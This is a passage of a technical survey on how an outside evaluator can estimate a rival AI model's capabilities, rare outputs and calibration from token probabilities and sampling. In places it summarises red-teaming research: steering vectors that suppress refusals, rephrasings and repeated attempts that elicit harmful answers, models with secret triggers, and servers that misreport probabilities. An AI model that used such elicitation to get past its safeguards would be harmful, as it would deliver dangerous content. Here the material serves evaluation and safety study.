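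That is good evidence that near-misses help predict later success. But Koh and colleagues fitted the relationship using known results from the large models, and they trained small and large models on the same data. An evaluator could try something similar with a model family whose weights a rival has published, but would be guessing that the relationship also holds for the rival's private models.

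The dispute continues. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the metric explanation as the main challenge to emergence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that metrics explain only some reported cases, because researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous scores and inside models during training. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), for example, reports abrupt changes that occur together in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary use. These measures describe the text a small model writes, so they are better evidence of sudden changes than of sudden gains in useful ability.

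A continuous score doesn't settle which model is better. In *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), capability had a correlation of +0.50 with performance when the score checked forecasts against a single threshold. The correlation was −0.42 at long horizons when the score covered the whole predicted range, because that score also penalised errors about extreme outcomes. An evaluator who chooses the score after seeing the results could therefore support either conclusion. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking whether an apparent jump survives changes of metric, question subset and prompt, and whether a new internal mechanism accompanies it. An outsider can do all of these checks except the last, which requires the weights.

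### From a near-miss to a capability

An evaluator would like to infer that a rival's model is close to a capability it doesn't yet show. Sometimes the model already has the capability. If it gives the right answer a probability of 0.3 and the user can check answers easily, ten independent attempts will include a right one 97% of the time. Where checking is hard or a single failure would be serious, the evaluator has to argue that a better prompt or a little more training would close the gap. That argument can fail before training is considered, because the reported probability may not measure what the evaluator thinks it does.

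One problem is that a right answer usually has several phrasings. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, give the example of someone who wants to submerge himself in water and must choose between a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A language model may put much of its probability on "bathtub", which isn't an option. This leaves little for "whirlpool bath", and "puddle" can win even though the model favours the right idea. Their correction divides each answer's probability by its probability after a neutral prompt:

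$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{P(y \mid \text{question})}{P(y \mid \text{“the answer is:”})}$$

A rare phrase such as "whirlpool bath" has a small denominator, which offsets its small numerator. The correction raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy on OpenbookQA, a set of elementary science questions, from 33.2% to 58.0%. But it lowered the model's accuracy on the easier ARC questions from 73.5% to 63.3%, so an evaluator can't assume it will help.

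Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) showed in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* how to tell when probability spread across synonyms could change which answer ranks first. Suppose "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35, which leaves 0.10 for everything else. Even if all of that belonged to synonyms of "puddle", its total would be only 0.45, and "whirlpool bath" would still rank first. An evaluator can run this check whenever the server returns the probabilities of the top two options. Listing the options with letters in the prompt raised their combined probability to nearly 100%, but two of the six models were most accurate when the prompt omitted the options, which is also when that combined probability was lowest.

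Lettered options therefore remove most of the competition, but many capabilities that interest governments involve long, free-form answers. If a correct 200-token solution has an average per-token probability of 0.9 (a geometric mean), the probability of that exact text is about 7 in 10 billion. This probability is tiny because the solution can be written in so many other ways, and it is little evidence of whether the model could produce one of them. Koh and colleagues also found that reference answers with stock phrases such as "I hope it is correct" were worse predictors, because such phrases are rare in training text. An evaluator that takes its reference solutions from a domestic model would probably penalise a rival's model for writing differently.

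First-token probabilities are harder to use with chat models, which may not begin their answer to a lettered question with a letter. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the option with the highest first-token probability to the answer that six chat models went on to write. On MMLU, the two disagreed 51.4% of the time for the smallest Llama 2 model, whose accuracy was 41.0% by its written answers and 34.9% by first tokens. For Mixtral, a stronger model, they disagreed on 9.0% of questions, and both methods gave almost the same accuracy. The wording of the prompt could also distort the probabilities badly. On a set of opinion questions, an example ending in "Answer: C" led the largest Llama 2 model to favour C as its first token about 85% of the time, while its written answers were much more evenly spread.

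These models are old, and the mismatch shrank as models improved, but the problem may persist wherever a model refuses to answer. The smallest Llama 2 model refused every question in MMLU's moral scenarios section, so its written answers scored zero, but its first-token probabilities still earned some marks. Questions about weapons or hacking are likely to provoke refusals too. *Look at the Text* (2024) also found that written answers were more robust to prompt changes than first-token probabilities, and it warns against relying on those probabilities alone. An evaluator can test for the problem by comparing the probabilities with written answers on a sample of the questions.

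The hardest case is a fluent plan that is wrong in one place. For example, a 200-token plan for repairing a database might be correct if it tells the operator to make a backup "before" deleting a file, and disastrous if it says "after". Model A gives "before" a probability of 0.01 and "after" 0.97, but it gives every other token 0.95 because the evaluator's wording is close to its own. Model B gives "before" 0.97 and "after" 0.01, but it gives the other tokens only 0.90 because it would phrase the plan differently. The average log-probability of the correct plan is −0.074 for A and −0.105 for B, so A scores higher even though it would almost certainly write the disastrous version.

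Comparing two plans that differ only in that word avoids this mistake. The margin at the decisive token is −4.57 for A and +4.57 for B, and the style of the surrounding prose affects it much less. Liao and colleagues do something similar when they score an agent's choice of tool separately from each value it passes to the tool. In their example, an agent must email a contract to Alice, and a call with the right tool but the wrong address would fail even though it looks almost correct.

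Even with this margin, the evaluator supplies all the text before the decisive word, so a model might favour the right word there and still never write the steps that lead up to it. The evaluator also needs a correct solution to know which word matters, so it has no correct plan to score for a task that its own experts can't do.

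## Estimating how often a model does something rare

Some capabilities matter even if a model succeeds only once in 10,000 attempts. Someone who wants a program that breaks into a particular system can run the model 10,000 times, test every result and keep any that work. An evaluator who tried ten times would almost certainly see only failures. Token probabilities seem well suited to this problem, because a server can report the probability of an output too rare to appear in any realistic sample.

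### Rare answers and rare prompts

"Rare" can mean two different things. It can mean that a fixed prompt seldom produces a certain kind of output when the server draws tokens at random. If $S$ is the set of all outputs that count as a success, the probability for prompt $x$ is

$$P(S \mid x) = \sum_{y \in S} p(y \mid x).$$

Under greedy decoding a prompt always produces the same output, so an output is rare only if few prompts lead to it. For a target token $t$ and a distribution of prompts $D$, the quantity is the share of prompts on which $t$ has the highest logit:

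$$P_{x \sim D}\big[z_t(x) > z_i(x) \text{ for all } i \neq t\big].$$

Suppose model A gives a token a probability of one in a billion on every prompt, while model B gives it a probability of 1 on one prompt in a billion and 0 on all the others. With random draws, both models emit the token about once per billion prompts. With greedy decoding, A never emits it and B still does. The token's log-probability on any single prompt would reveal how often A emits it, but checking one prompt on B would almost certainly show a probability of zero. A model with a secret trigger phrase would behave like B.

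### What a run of failures shows

If a model's true success rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ failures in a row is $(1-p)^n$, or about $e^{-np}$ when $p$ is small. This falls to 5% when $np = \ln 20$, or about 3. After $n$ attempts without a success, an evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about $3/n$. This bound is 3% after 100 attempts, 0.03% after 10,000, and one in a billion after three billion.

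A server that scores supplied text can report a probability of about one in a billion in a single request, as a log-probability of −20.7, though no outsider could practically draw enough samples to check it. A top-20 list would rarely include a token this improbable.

The $3/n$ bound applies only to the conditions of the test. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model that AISI tested could complete it with a budget below 30 million tokens. A hundred failures with a smaller budget would have bounded the success rate only at that budget, and an attacker might have a larger one.

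### A reference solution gives only a lower bound

Any one wording of a long solution is improbable, even for a model that can solve the task. If a 300-token solution has an average log-probability of −0.15 per token, its total log-probability is −45 and its probability is about 3 in $10^{20}$. The model might still solve the task half the time if there are more than $10^{19}$ other solutions of similar probability. An average of 1.16 equally likely choices per token is enough to produce that many over 300 tokens.

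The probability of a reference solution is therefore a lower bound on the success rate. A high value would establish the capability. For short answers, the evaluator can add up the probabilities of all acceptable forms, but for longer ones it has to estimate the total without listing them.

Importance sampling does this by drawing outputs from a different model, one that succeeds more often, and then correcting for the substitution. If that other model writes output $y_i$ with probability $q(y_i \mid x)$, and $h(y_i)$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the estimate from $k$ outputs is

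$$\hat{P}(S \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(y_i \mid x)}{q(y_i \mid x)}\, h(y_i).$$

For example, if half the outputs succeed and each success is 5,000 times less probable under the model being tested, the estimate is 0.5/5,000, or one in 10,000.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal et al., 2026) applied this to five safety-trained models with public weights and 313 harmful requests. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When the team drew 10,000 answers to each request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. To reduce the sampling needed, the team made an unsafe version of each model by adding a vector to its activations that pushes it away from refusing. Sampling from these versions matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were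 enough to estimate probabilities around one in 10,000.

This method needs access to activations as well as log-probabilities, so it can't run on a rival's server. An evaluator could instead generate solutions with a domestic model and have the server score them, which requires only log-probabilities for supplied text. But the number of samples required grows roughly exponentially with the total divergence between the two models. If their successful solutions diverge by an average of 0.1 per token, in natural-log units, the total over 300 tokens is 30, so the evaluator would need roughly $e^{30}$, or about ten trillion, samples.

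Angell and colleagues also used a method that may transfer better. Their unsafe model wrote only the opening of an answer and the original model wrote the rest, so the combined process could differ from the original model only in the opening. They leave to future work methods that need only supplied openings and output probabilities, but such methods look promising. Suppose a model starts a proof with "Use induction" once in 1,000 attempts and then succeeds half the time. An evaluator can read the 0.001 from the log-probabilities, then supply the opening and sample 100 continuations. The estimated probability that the model uses this opening and succeeds is 0.0005, with a standard error of about 10% of its value. Plain sampling would need about 200,000 requests for the same precision.

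This is still a lower bound, because other openings might also lead to a proof. But it includes every continuation of the chosen opening, so it can be much tighter than the probability of one complete text. The evaluator has to guess a good opening, and with top-20 access, each token in that opening must be among the 20 listed for its position.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a model produces rare outputs, using text alone. The method cuts a completion at a random point and has the model write a new ending. It keeps the new version if that version scores higher on the trait of interest, and sometimes even if it scores lower. Because the model itself wrote the new ending, its token probabilities cancel out of the rule for keeping or rejecting it, so the evaluator doesn't need to see them. The evaluator does need a server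 that can continue a partial answer. The method then combines runs that favor the trait to different degrees to estimate how often it occurs naturally.

The test model, TinyStories-8M, writes children's stories, and the trait was text that is hard to read. With about 400 million tokens for each approach, plain sampling found no examples of the most extreme text, while the new method could estimate frequencies orders of magnitude lower. Readability changes gradually, however, so the search can improve in small steps. A program that breaks into a system either works or doesn't, and Dorman and colleagues note that a trait of this kind needs a smoother substitute, such as the number of tests passed when the output is software. More elaborate versions of the method also need log-probabilities.

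### Milestones and expert help

Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues at Google DeepMind had already run into this problem with agents in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). They considered the probability of a single expert-written solution, which has the weakness described above, and also proposed two methods that need no log-probabilities.

Their milestone method splits a task into stages, starts the agent from a prepared state at each one and multiplies the success rates. If the rates for three stages are 0.1, 0.05 and 0.2, the agent completes the whole task once in 1,000 attempts. A hundred runs at each stage would give a usable estimate of all three rates, whereas 300 complete runs would probably contain no successes. In their other method, expert best-of-N, the agent proposes several next actions and a human expert picks the best. The calculation then reduces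 the estimate to allow for the expert's help.

Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) tested both methods in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*. The estimates varied less than those from plain sampling, but they were biased. Milestone estimates were too low on many real-world tasks because the method's assumptions are restrictive. For example, it gives an agent no credit for being able to finish by a route the milestones don't include. Expert best-of-N estimates were too low on every task, and by a larger margin, which Højmark and colleagues attribute to the correction for the expert's help. Such a correction could produce this error if it counts a choice among four proposals as a one-in-four chance, because that treats the other three as failures even if two of them would also have worked. For an evaluator worried about a rival's dangerous capabilities, underestimating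 is usually a worse mistake than overestimating.

The milestone method often produces only failures, and what they imply about the agent's chance of finishing depends on whether it keeps its progress after a mistake. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a task with four milestones and an agent that fails all ten runs at each. At 97.5% confidence, this record is compatible with a success rate of 8.8% at every milestone. If each failure sends the agent back to the start, it needs four successes in a row, and its chance of finishing stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts at individual milestones. If the agent keeps its progress, its chance stays below 1% for only 10 attempts.

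Real agents can often save their work, so 10 is probably the more relevant number. Both limits assume that the agent does no better in real use than from the prepared states, and the test can't show whether that is true.

### Finding the prompts that trigger an output

Under greedy decoding, the evaluator must search over prompts, which is harder from outside. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared four methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. They built eight kinds of random prompt, such as strings of Spanish tokens or fragments of Python code, choosing each token independently. For each kind, they ran about 4.3 billion prompts to measure how often each token was the model's top choice. They then picked up to 256 tokens with frequencies between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and allowed each method about 65,000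 runs of the model, in which plain sampling would almost always find nothing.

Two of the methods use importance sampling over prompts. One samples input tokens more often if they tend to increase the target's logit, treating each position separately. The other takes a random walk through prompts, changing one token at a time and favouring changes that raise that logit. Both need gradients, which show how changing the input would change the logit.

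Wu and Hilton's other approach, activation extrapolation, doesn't require finding a prompt that triggers the behavior. One version splits the activations just before the output into two uncorrelated parts, then pairs the first part from each prompt with the second part from every prompt. This turns 65,000 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. A simpler version measures the gap between the highest logit and the target's logit on each prompt, then uses a bell curve to extrapolate how often the gap would reach zero.

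They scored an estimate $q$ of a true frequency $p$ as $p/q - \ln(p/q) - 1$, where lower is better. An estimate ten times too high scores 1.4, and one ten times too low scores 6.7. The table gives the average scores.

| Method | Access needed | One layer | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | None | 2.49 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve fitted to margins | Log-probabilities for the full vocabulary | 2.36 | 2.48 |
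| Recombined activations | Activations and output weights | 1.70 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | Gradients | 1.37 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | Gradients | 1.55 | 1.48 |

Even the best result for four layers is slightly worse than the penalty for overestimating every frequency tenfold. The only method an outsider could run from log-probabilities barely beat a constant guess. It also needs the target's log-probability on ordinary prompts, where the target would usually rank far below the top 20.

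*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) used the same models and prompts and found problems with the scoring. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often finds no triggering prompt and returns an estimate of zero, which would make the score infinite. Wu and Hilton had avoided this by adjusting every method's output with a formula fitted to the true frequencies. An evaluator wouldn't know those frequencies in practice, so the table probably makes the methods that use gradients look better than they are.

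Parulekar and Liu proposed a score that stays finite when the estimate is zero and lets the user decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. They also added a method that searches among activations. It starts with typical ones, keeps those closest to producing the target, makes altered copies of them and repeats with a higher threshold. The estimate is the product of the fractions kept in each round, so nine rounds that each keep a tenth would give one in a billion.

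The new method generally did better than recombined activations when the score penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally. When the score penalized underestimates much more, recombined activations did better, because their estimates tend to be too high. An evaluator therefore has to decide how much each kind of error matters before choosing a method.

The true frequencies are also uncertain. A token that comes up once in a billion prompts would appear only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its estimated frequency would have a standard error of about 48%. The search among activations can also reach combinations that no real prompt would produce. Nobody has shown that these results carry over from single tokens in four-layer models to long outputs from current models.

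### From a few hundred prompts to a hundred thousand

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, combined the two kinds of rarity. They measured the probability that each prompt produces an unwanted output under random sampling, which they call its elicitation probability, and then studied how that probability varies across prompts. Most of the danger often comes from a few prompts with unusually high values. If $Q(n)$ is the elicitation probability that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds, their method assumes that for large $n$

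$$-\ln Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-\beta},$$

where $C$ and $\beta$ are positive constants fitted to the ten highest values in the test set.

Suppose one prompt in 100 has a probability above one in a billion of producing the unwanted output, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in ten million. The negative natural logarithm of the probability has fallen from 20.7 to 16.1, or to 0.78 times its earlier value. If it falls by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in prompts, the worst prompt in 100,000 should have a probability of about 6 in 100,000. An evaluator could make this forecast without seeing any unwanted outputs.

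The team generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and tested them on several Claude models. They usually measured the log-probability of one fixed sentence of instructions, or of a telling keyword after a beginning they had supplied. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among up to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, while a simpler method that fitted a log-normal curve to all the prompts was too low in 72%.

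Measuring the probability of one fixed sentence misses answers that give the same instructions in other words. Jones and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku using only the model's text output. They sampled 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts, or 500 for some substances, and counted those that contained the keyword. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. The two results aren't directly comparable, because 100 samples can't reliably measure a probability much below 1%, while log-probabilities can measure far smaller ones. But they suggest that the pattern in the tail isn't limited to one sentence.

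The forecasts assume that later prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, which is a strong assumption about a rival's users. Even small changes in wording can matter a lot. When Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's probability of giving a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 0.19. An evaluator who tests only one wording therefore learns little about the others. With a random 30% of thousands of rephrased prompts, however, Angell and colleagues could still predict the worst cases among the full set.

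### Repeated attempts and power laws

If a model solves problem $i$ with probability $p_i$ on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$\text{pass}_i@k = 1 - (1-p_i)^k.$$

On a single problem, the chance that all $k$ attempts fail shrinks exponentially with $k$. Earlier researchers had found that the average success rate over a whole benchmark improves much more slowly, with its negative logarithm following a power law, $a k^{-b}$. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explained this gap by differences in difficulty among the problems.

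Suppose the success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average rate is 0.5, and a problem with exactly that rate remains unsolved after ten attempts only 0.1% of the time. But 9% of problems across the benchmark remain unsolved, because those with success rates near 0 are rarely solved in ten attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent $b$ exactly when the density of problems near $p = 0$ is proportional to $p^{b-1}$. They found this pattern in older data on 128 mathematics problems and on 159 harmful requests to models that included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Llama 3 8B was an exception because attackers broke its safeguards on every request within the allowed number of attempts, leaving no hard cases to slow the average down.

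An evaluator can use the exponent to estimate how much a rival could gain by making more attempts. With $b = 0.3$, a model that solves 37% of a benchmark's problems within 100 attempts would solve 61% within 1,000 and 78% within 10,000. Schaeffer and colleagues estimate the exponent by fitting a curve to the distribution of success rates, including the share of problems with no successes yet. In tests on artificial data, this method had about a tenth of the relative error of fitting a line to the averages, or matched its accuracy with 100 to 10,000 times less computation.

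The method needs only counts of successes, so it works on a server that returns no probabilities. But it has to infer the shape of the curve for the unsolved problems, where success rates of one in 2,000 and one in a billion can both produce no successes in 1,000 attempts. Log-probabilities could distinguish these rates for problems with short answers that the model gives without reasoning first. For a long proof or a working program, the evaluator has only the lower bound from a reference solution.

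## Calibration and what a model knows but does not say

The methods above treat a reported probability as the rate at which the model gives an answer, but an evaluator can also treat it as a measure of confidence. A model is calibrated if it is right on 90% of the answers it gives a probability of 0.9, 60% of those it gives 0.6, and so on. A reported probability can match the model's behaviour and still be useless as a measure of confidence. If a model always names Lyon as the capital of France, a reported probability of 1 for Lyon is an accurate rate, even though the answer is wrong.

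Calibration is also different from accuracy. A model that gives each option 0.5 on every true/false question is perfectly calibrated, though its accuracy is no better than chance. An evaluator can ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage after each answer, even if the server returns only text. But that percentage is itself generated text, and a model may write "80%" after an answer to which it gave a probability of 0.99.

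### Computing calibration error

To check calibration, an evaluator groups a model's answers by their reported probability and compares that probability with the share of answers in each group that were right.

| Reported probability | Answers | Right | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 200 | 50% | 10 |
| 0.80 | 300 | 60% | 20 |
| 0.95 | 500 | 90% | 5 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each group. Here it is 10.5 points, and the model is overconfident at every level. Small groups inflate the ECE. With only 20 answers at 0.8 confidence, a perfectly calibrated model would show an average gap of about 7 points by chance.

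The Brier score can be applied to a single event, whether the chosen answer is right. It is then the average squared difference between the reported probability and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If group $m$ contains a share $w_m$ of the answers, with reported probability $c_m$ and accuracy $a_m$, and $\bar{a}$ is the overall accuracy, then

$$\text{Brier} = \sum_m w_m (c_m - a_m)^2 \;-\; \sum_m w_m (a_m - \bar{a})^2 \;+\; \bar{a}(1-\bar{a}).$$

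In the example this is 0.015 − 0.030 + 0.197 = 0.182. The first term is the calibration error. The second is discrimination, which is large when the reported probabilities separate questions the model gets right from those it gets wrong. The third depends only on overall accuracy, which is 73%. The log score (the average negative log of the probability given to the actual result) splits the same way, into 0.046 − 0.080 + 0.583 = 0.549.

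Accuracy and discrimination are evidence about capability, but calibration error mostly isn't. Anyone with the table can relabel probabilities of 0.60, 0.80 and 0.95 as 0.50, 0.60 and 0.90, which improves the Brier score to 0.167 without changing any answers. An evaluator should also check accuracy directly instead of relying on the third term, which is the same whether a model is right 27% or 73% of the time.

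### How post-training changes calibration

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic's base models with up to 52 billion parameters. The larger models' probabilities were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, but replacing the last option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration much worse.

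The team then had the models judge their own answers. They put a question and the model's answer into a new prompt, asked whether the answer was true or false, and read the probability of "true", which they called P(True). Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was usually near 50% and poorly calibrated. With 20 examples, calibration improved, and answers that the largest model rated above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers overall. An outside evaluator can run this test with top-k access. It also works for long answers such as programs, where the probability of the exact text is of little use.

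Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict from the question alone whether they would answer it correctly. The predictions were well calibrated on trivia, which the training covered, but often poorly calibrated on other tasks. This method requires training the model, so an outsider can't use it.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows that, on part of MMLU, the base model's probabilities for the lettered options closely matched how often those options were right, but the match was much worse after post-training. Kadavath and colleagues had seen the same loss of calibration in a model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, but dividing its logits by 2.5 largely restored calibration on three tests.

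The training objectives help explain the difference. If a base model is right only 60% of the time when it is 70% confident, lowering its confidence would reduce its loss, so next-token training tends to correct the error. Suppose instead that a model is rewarded for right answers. On some kind of question, A is right 60% of the time and B 40%, and the model can't tell the cases apart. Answering A 60% of the time and B 40% earns the reward on 52% of questions, but always answering A earns it on 60%. This training therefore pushes the probability of A towards 1, although A is still right only 60% of the time.

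Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with a reward for right answers. The model's average confidence on a set of competition problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its calibration error, counting only groups where confidence exceeded accuracy, rose from 0.31 to 0.36, even though the model had become more accurate. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) describes models trained this way as systematically overconfident.

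Reasoning before answering can also worsen calibration. In Fu and colleagues' experiment on MMLU, step-by-step reasoning raised the ECE of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.11 to 0.28. GPT-4o's ECE fell slightly overall, from 0.13 to 0.11, but rose from 0.07 to 0.09 on questions where it chose the same option with and without reasoning. Its Brier score over all questions improved from 0.28 to 0.22, probably because reasoning made the model more accurate.

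The same reported probability can correspond to different accuracy in different models. According to *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), GPT-4's answers with an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers at a similar level were right only 55% of the time. An evaluator comparing a rival's model with a domestic one would have to make a separate table for each, showing how often its answers are right at each level of probability.

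### Calibration over meanings and in words

Open questions need a different measure of confidence, because one answer can be worded in many ways. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled 50 responses to each question and grouped them by meaning. If 35 of the 50 mean Paris, the model's confidence in Paris is 70%. An evaluator needs only the text of the responses to do this, so a server can't distort the result by reporting false log-probabilities.

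In more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, including the smallest. More accurate base models weren't better calibrated, which is further evidence that calibration is a poor indicator of capability. Many post-trained models were overconfident. In one family based on Mistral 7B, a version trained to imitate example answers stayed fairly well calibrated, but it lost that calibration after further training on preferences between answers.

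Base models that reasoned step by step on mathematics problems were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right but often made up only a modest share of the samples. Nakkiran and colleagues expected reasoning to disrupt calibration, because next-token training can correct a model's confidence only if the model can predict its own answer before it starts writing, which it usually can't do on a hard problem.

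Stated confidence can improve even where token probabilities get worse. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that reasoning models' stated percentages were better calibrated than those of comparable models without reasoning in 33 of 36 settings. *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) found that calibration improved consistently on reasoning tasks but less consistently on factual questions, where some small reasoning models did worse. *CALIBER* (2026) points out that the timing of the request also matters, because confidence stated before reasoning is about whether the model can solve the question, while confidence stated afterwards is about whether the answer it reached is correct.

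Developers can also train for calibration directly. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) found that ordinary reasoning training substantially worsened calibration on unfamiliar tasks, while adding a reward for calibration improved it. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to state its confidence after reasoning and cut its average expected calibration error on five mathematics tests from 0.435 to 0.128, with about the same accuracy as ordinary training. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) trains a model so that its sampled answers agree with one another when they are right and disagree when they are wrong, which changes the probabilities themselves. An outsider who doesn't know which of these methods a rival used can't predict how well calibrated the rival's model will be.

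### Knowledge that token probabilities miss

A model's weights can contain information that isn't reflected in its output probabilities. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a book or which company made a vehicle. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers, added the right answer if it hadn't come up, and used another model to grade them all. They then scored every answer in four ways and counted how often a right answer scored higher than a wrong one.

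Three of the scores used token probabilities: the probability of the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and P(True). The fourth came from a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's activations whether an answer is right. Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on separate questions.

The probe ranked answers better than the methods based on token probabilities for every model and every type of question. Its score was on average 40% higher than the best of those methods, 57% higher for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01. P(True) rated "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" equally, at 0.98. Only the probe ranked both right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", above all the wrong ones.

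On 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer first even though it had never appeared in 1,000 samples. An evaluator who sees only logits could therefore underestimate what a rival with access to the weights might extract. The gap varied so much between models that no standard correction would be reliable. The gap is also hard to exploit, since using the probe to choose among the 1,000 sampled answers raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the right answer had always been among the candidates, but the rival would need some way to generate it.

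Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) argue in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* that the logits contain most of this supposedly hidden knowledge. They asked a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters whether 1,200 conclusions followed from given premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time. A probe on its activations scored a valid conclusion higher than an invalid one 96% of the time. The logit for "yes" was always higher than the logit for "no", but the margin was larger for a valid conclusion than for an invalid one 89% of the time.

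An evaluator could correct this with the log-probabilities of the two words. Requiring a larger margin before counting an answer as "yes" raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the margin ranked conclusions almost as well as the probe (98.0% against 98.9%). The correction doesn't always work. When the team replaced "yes" and "no" with arbitrary letters, the margins of a 4-billion-parameter model ranked almost every pair backwards in one arrangement, and changing the threshold can't fix that.

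A bad threshold can't explain Gekhman and colleagues' result, however. They compared answers to the same question, so adding a constant to every score would leave the ranking unchanged. The two studies do differ in how much better a probe ranked answers than token probabilities did. The tasks may explain the difference, since one required recalling obscure facts and the other required checking a conclusion against premises in the prompt. Both studies used small models, so the size of the gap in a current frontier model is unknown.

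Better prompts can recover some of the missing knowledge without access to the weights. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the passage that originally preceded it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without reasoning they could not reliably answer ordinary questions about 25–33% of them. Across the models, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that were stored but not directly recalled. An evaluator should therefore supply context and allow reasoning before concluding that a rival's model does not know something.

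### Whether calibration can expose a false report

Suppose a server reports a probability of 0.9 for its chosen answer on 100 two-option questions, and 70 of the answers are right. The gap is more than four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance. In log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, 0.9 is 2.20 and 0.7 is 0.85. Temperature divides the log-odds, so a temperature of 2.20/0.85, or about 2.6, would turn the reported 0.9 into 0.7. The server could have started with calibrated probabilities and multiplied their log-odds by that factor.

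But Kadavath and colleagues needed almost the same correction, 2.5, for a model whose probabilities nobody had falsified. Checking other confidence levels wouldn't show whether the probabilities had been falsified. If they had been sharpened by a factor of 2.6, answers reported at 0.6 would be right 54% of the time and those at 0.99 would be right 85% of the time. A model with unfalsified probabilities that a single temperature can correct would show the same curve. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) note in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* that changing the temperature in a two-option case is equivalent to having a model with a different level of confidence.

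Good calibration isn't proof of an honest report either. If a post-trained model assigns its answers a probability of 0.9 but is right 70% of the time, a server that flattens its probabilities with a temperature of 2.6 will report 0.7. This false report would look perfectly calibrated, and so less suspicious than the true one.

A single undisclosed temperature has less effect on the parts of the score that bear on capability. On two-option questions, it changes neither which answer is more probable nor how the questions rank by confidence, so accuracy and discrimination stay the same and only the calibration term changes.

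Uniform underconfidence would be more suspicious than overconfidence, at least on lettered multiple-choice questions that a post-trained model answers directly. If answers reported at 0.7 were right 90% of the time across many subjects, flattened probabilities would explain the gap, but post-training would not, because it usually raises confidence.

Underconfidence can have innocent causes, but most apply to other kinds of test. One is the step-by-step reasoning that Nakkiran and colleagues studied in base models. Another is a task with many valid outputs, such as translation, where the model divides its probability among them. *Are Generative Models Underconfident?* (2025) reports this pattern and describes it as unlikely in multiple-choice questions. An evaluator could also make a model look underconfident by reading its probabilities with reasoning switched off and marking its answers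 with reasoning switched on. Training for calibration might also overshoot and leave the model underconfident on unfamiliar questions, which an outsider couldn't rule out.

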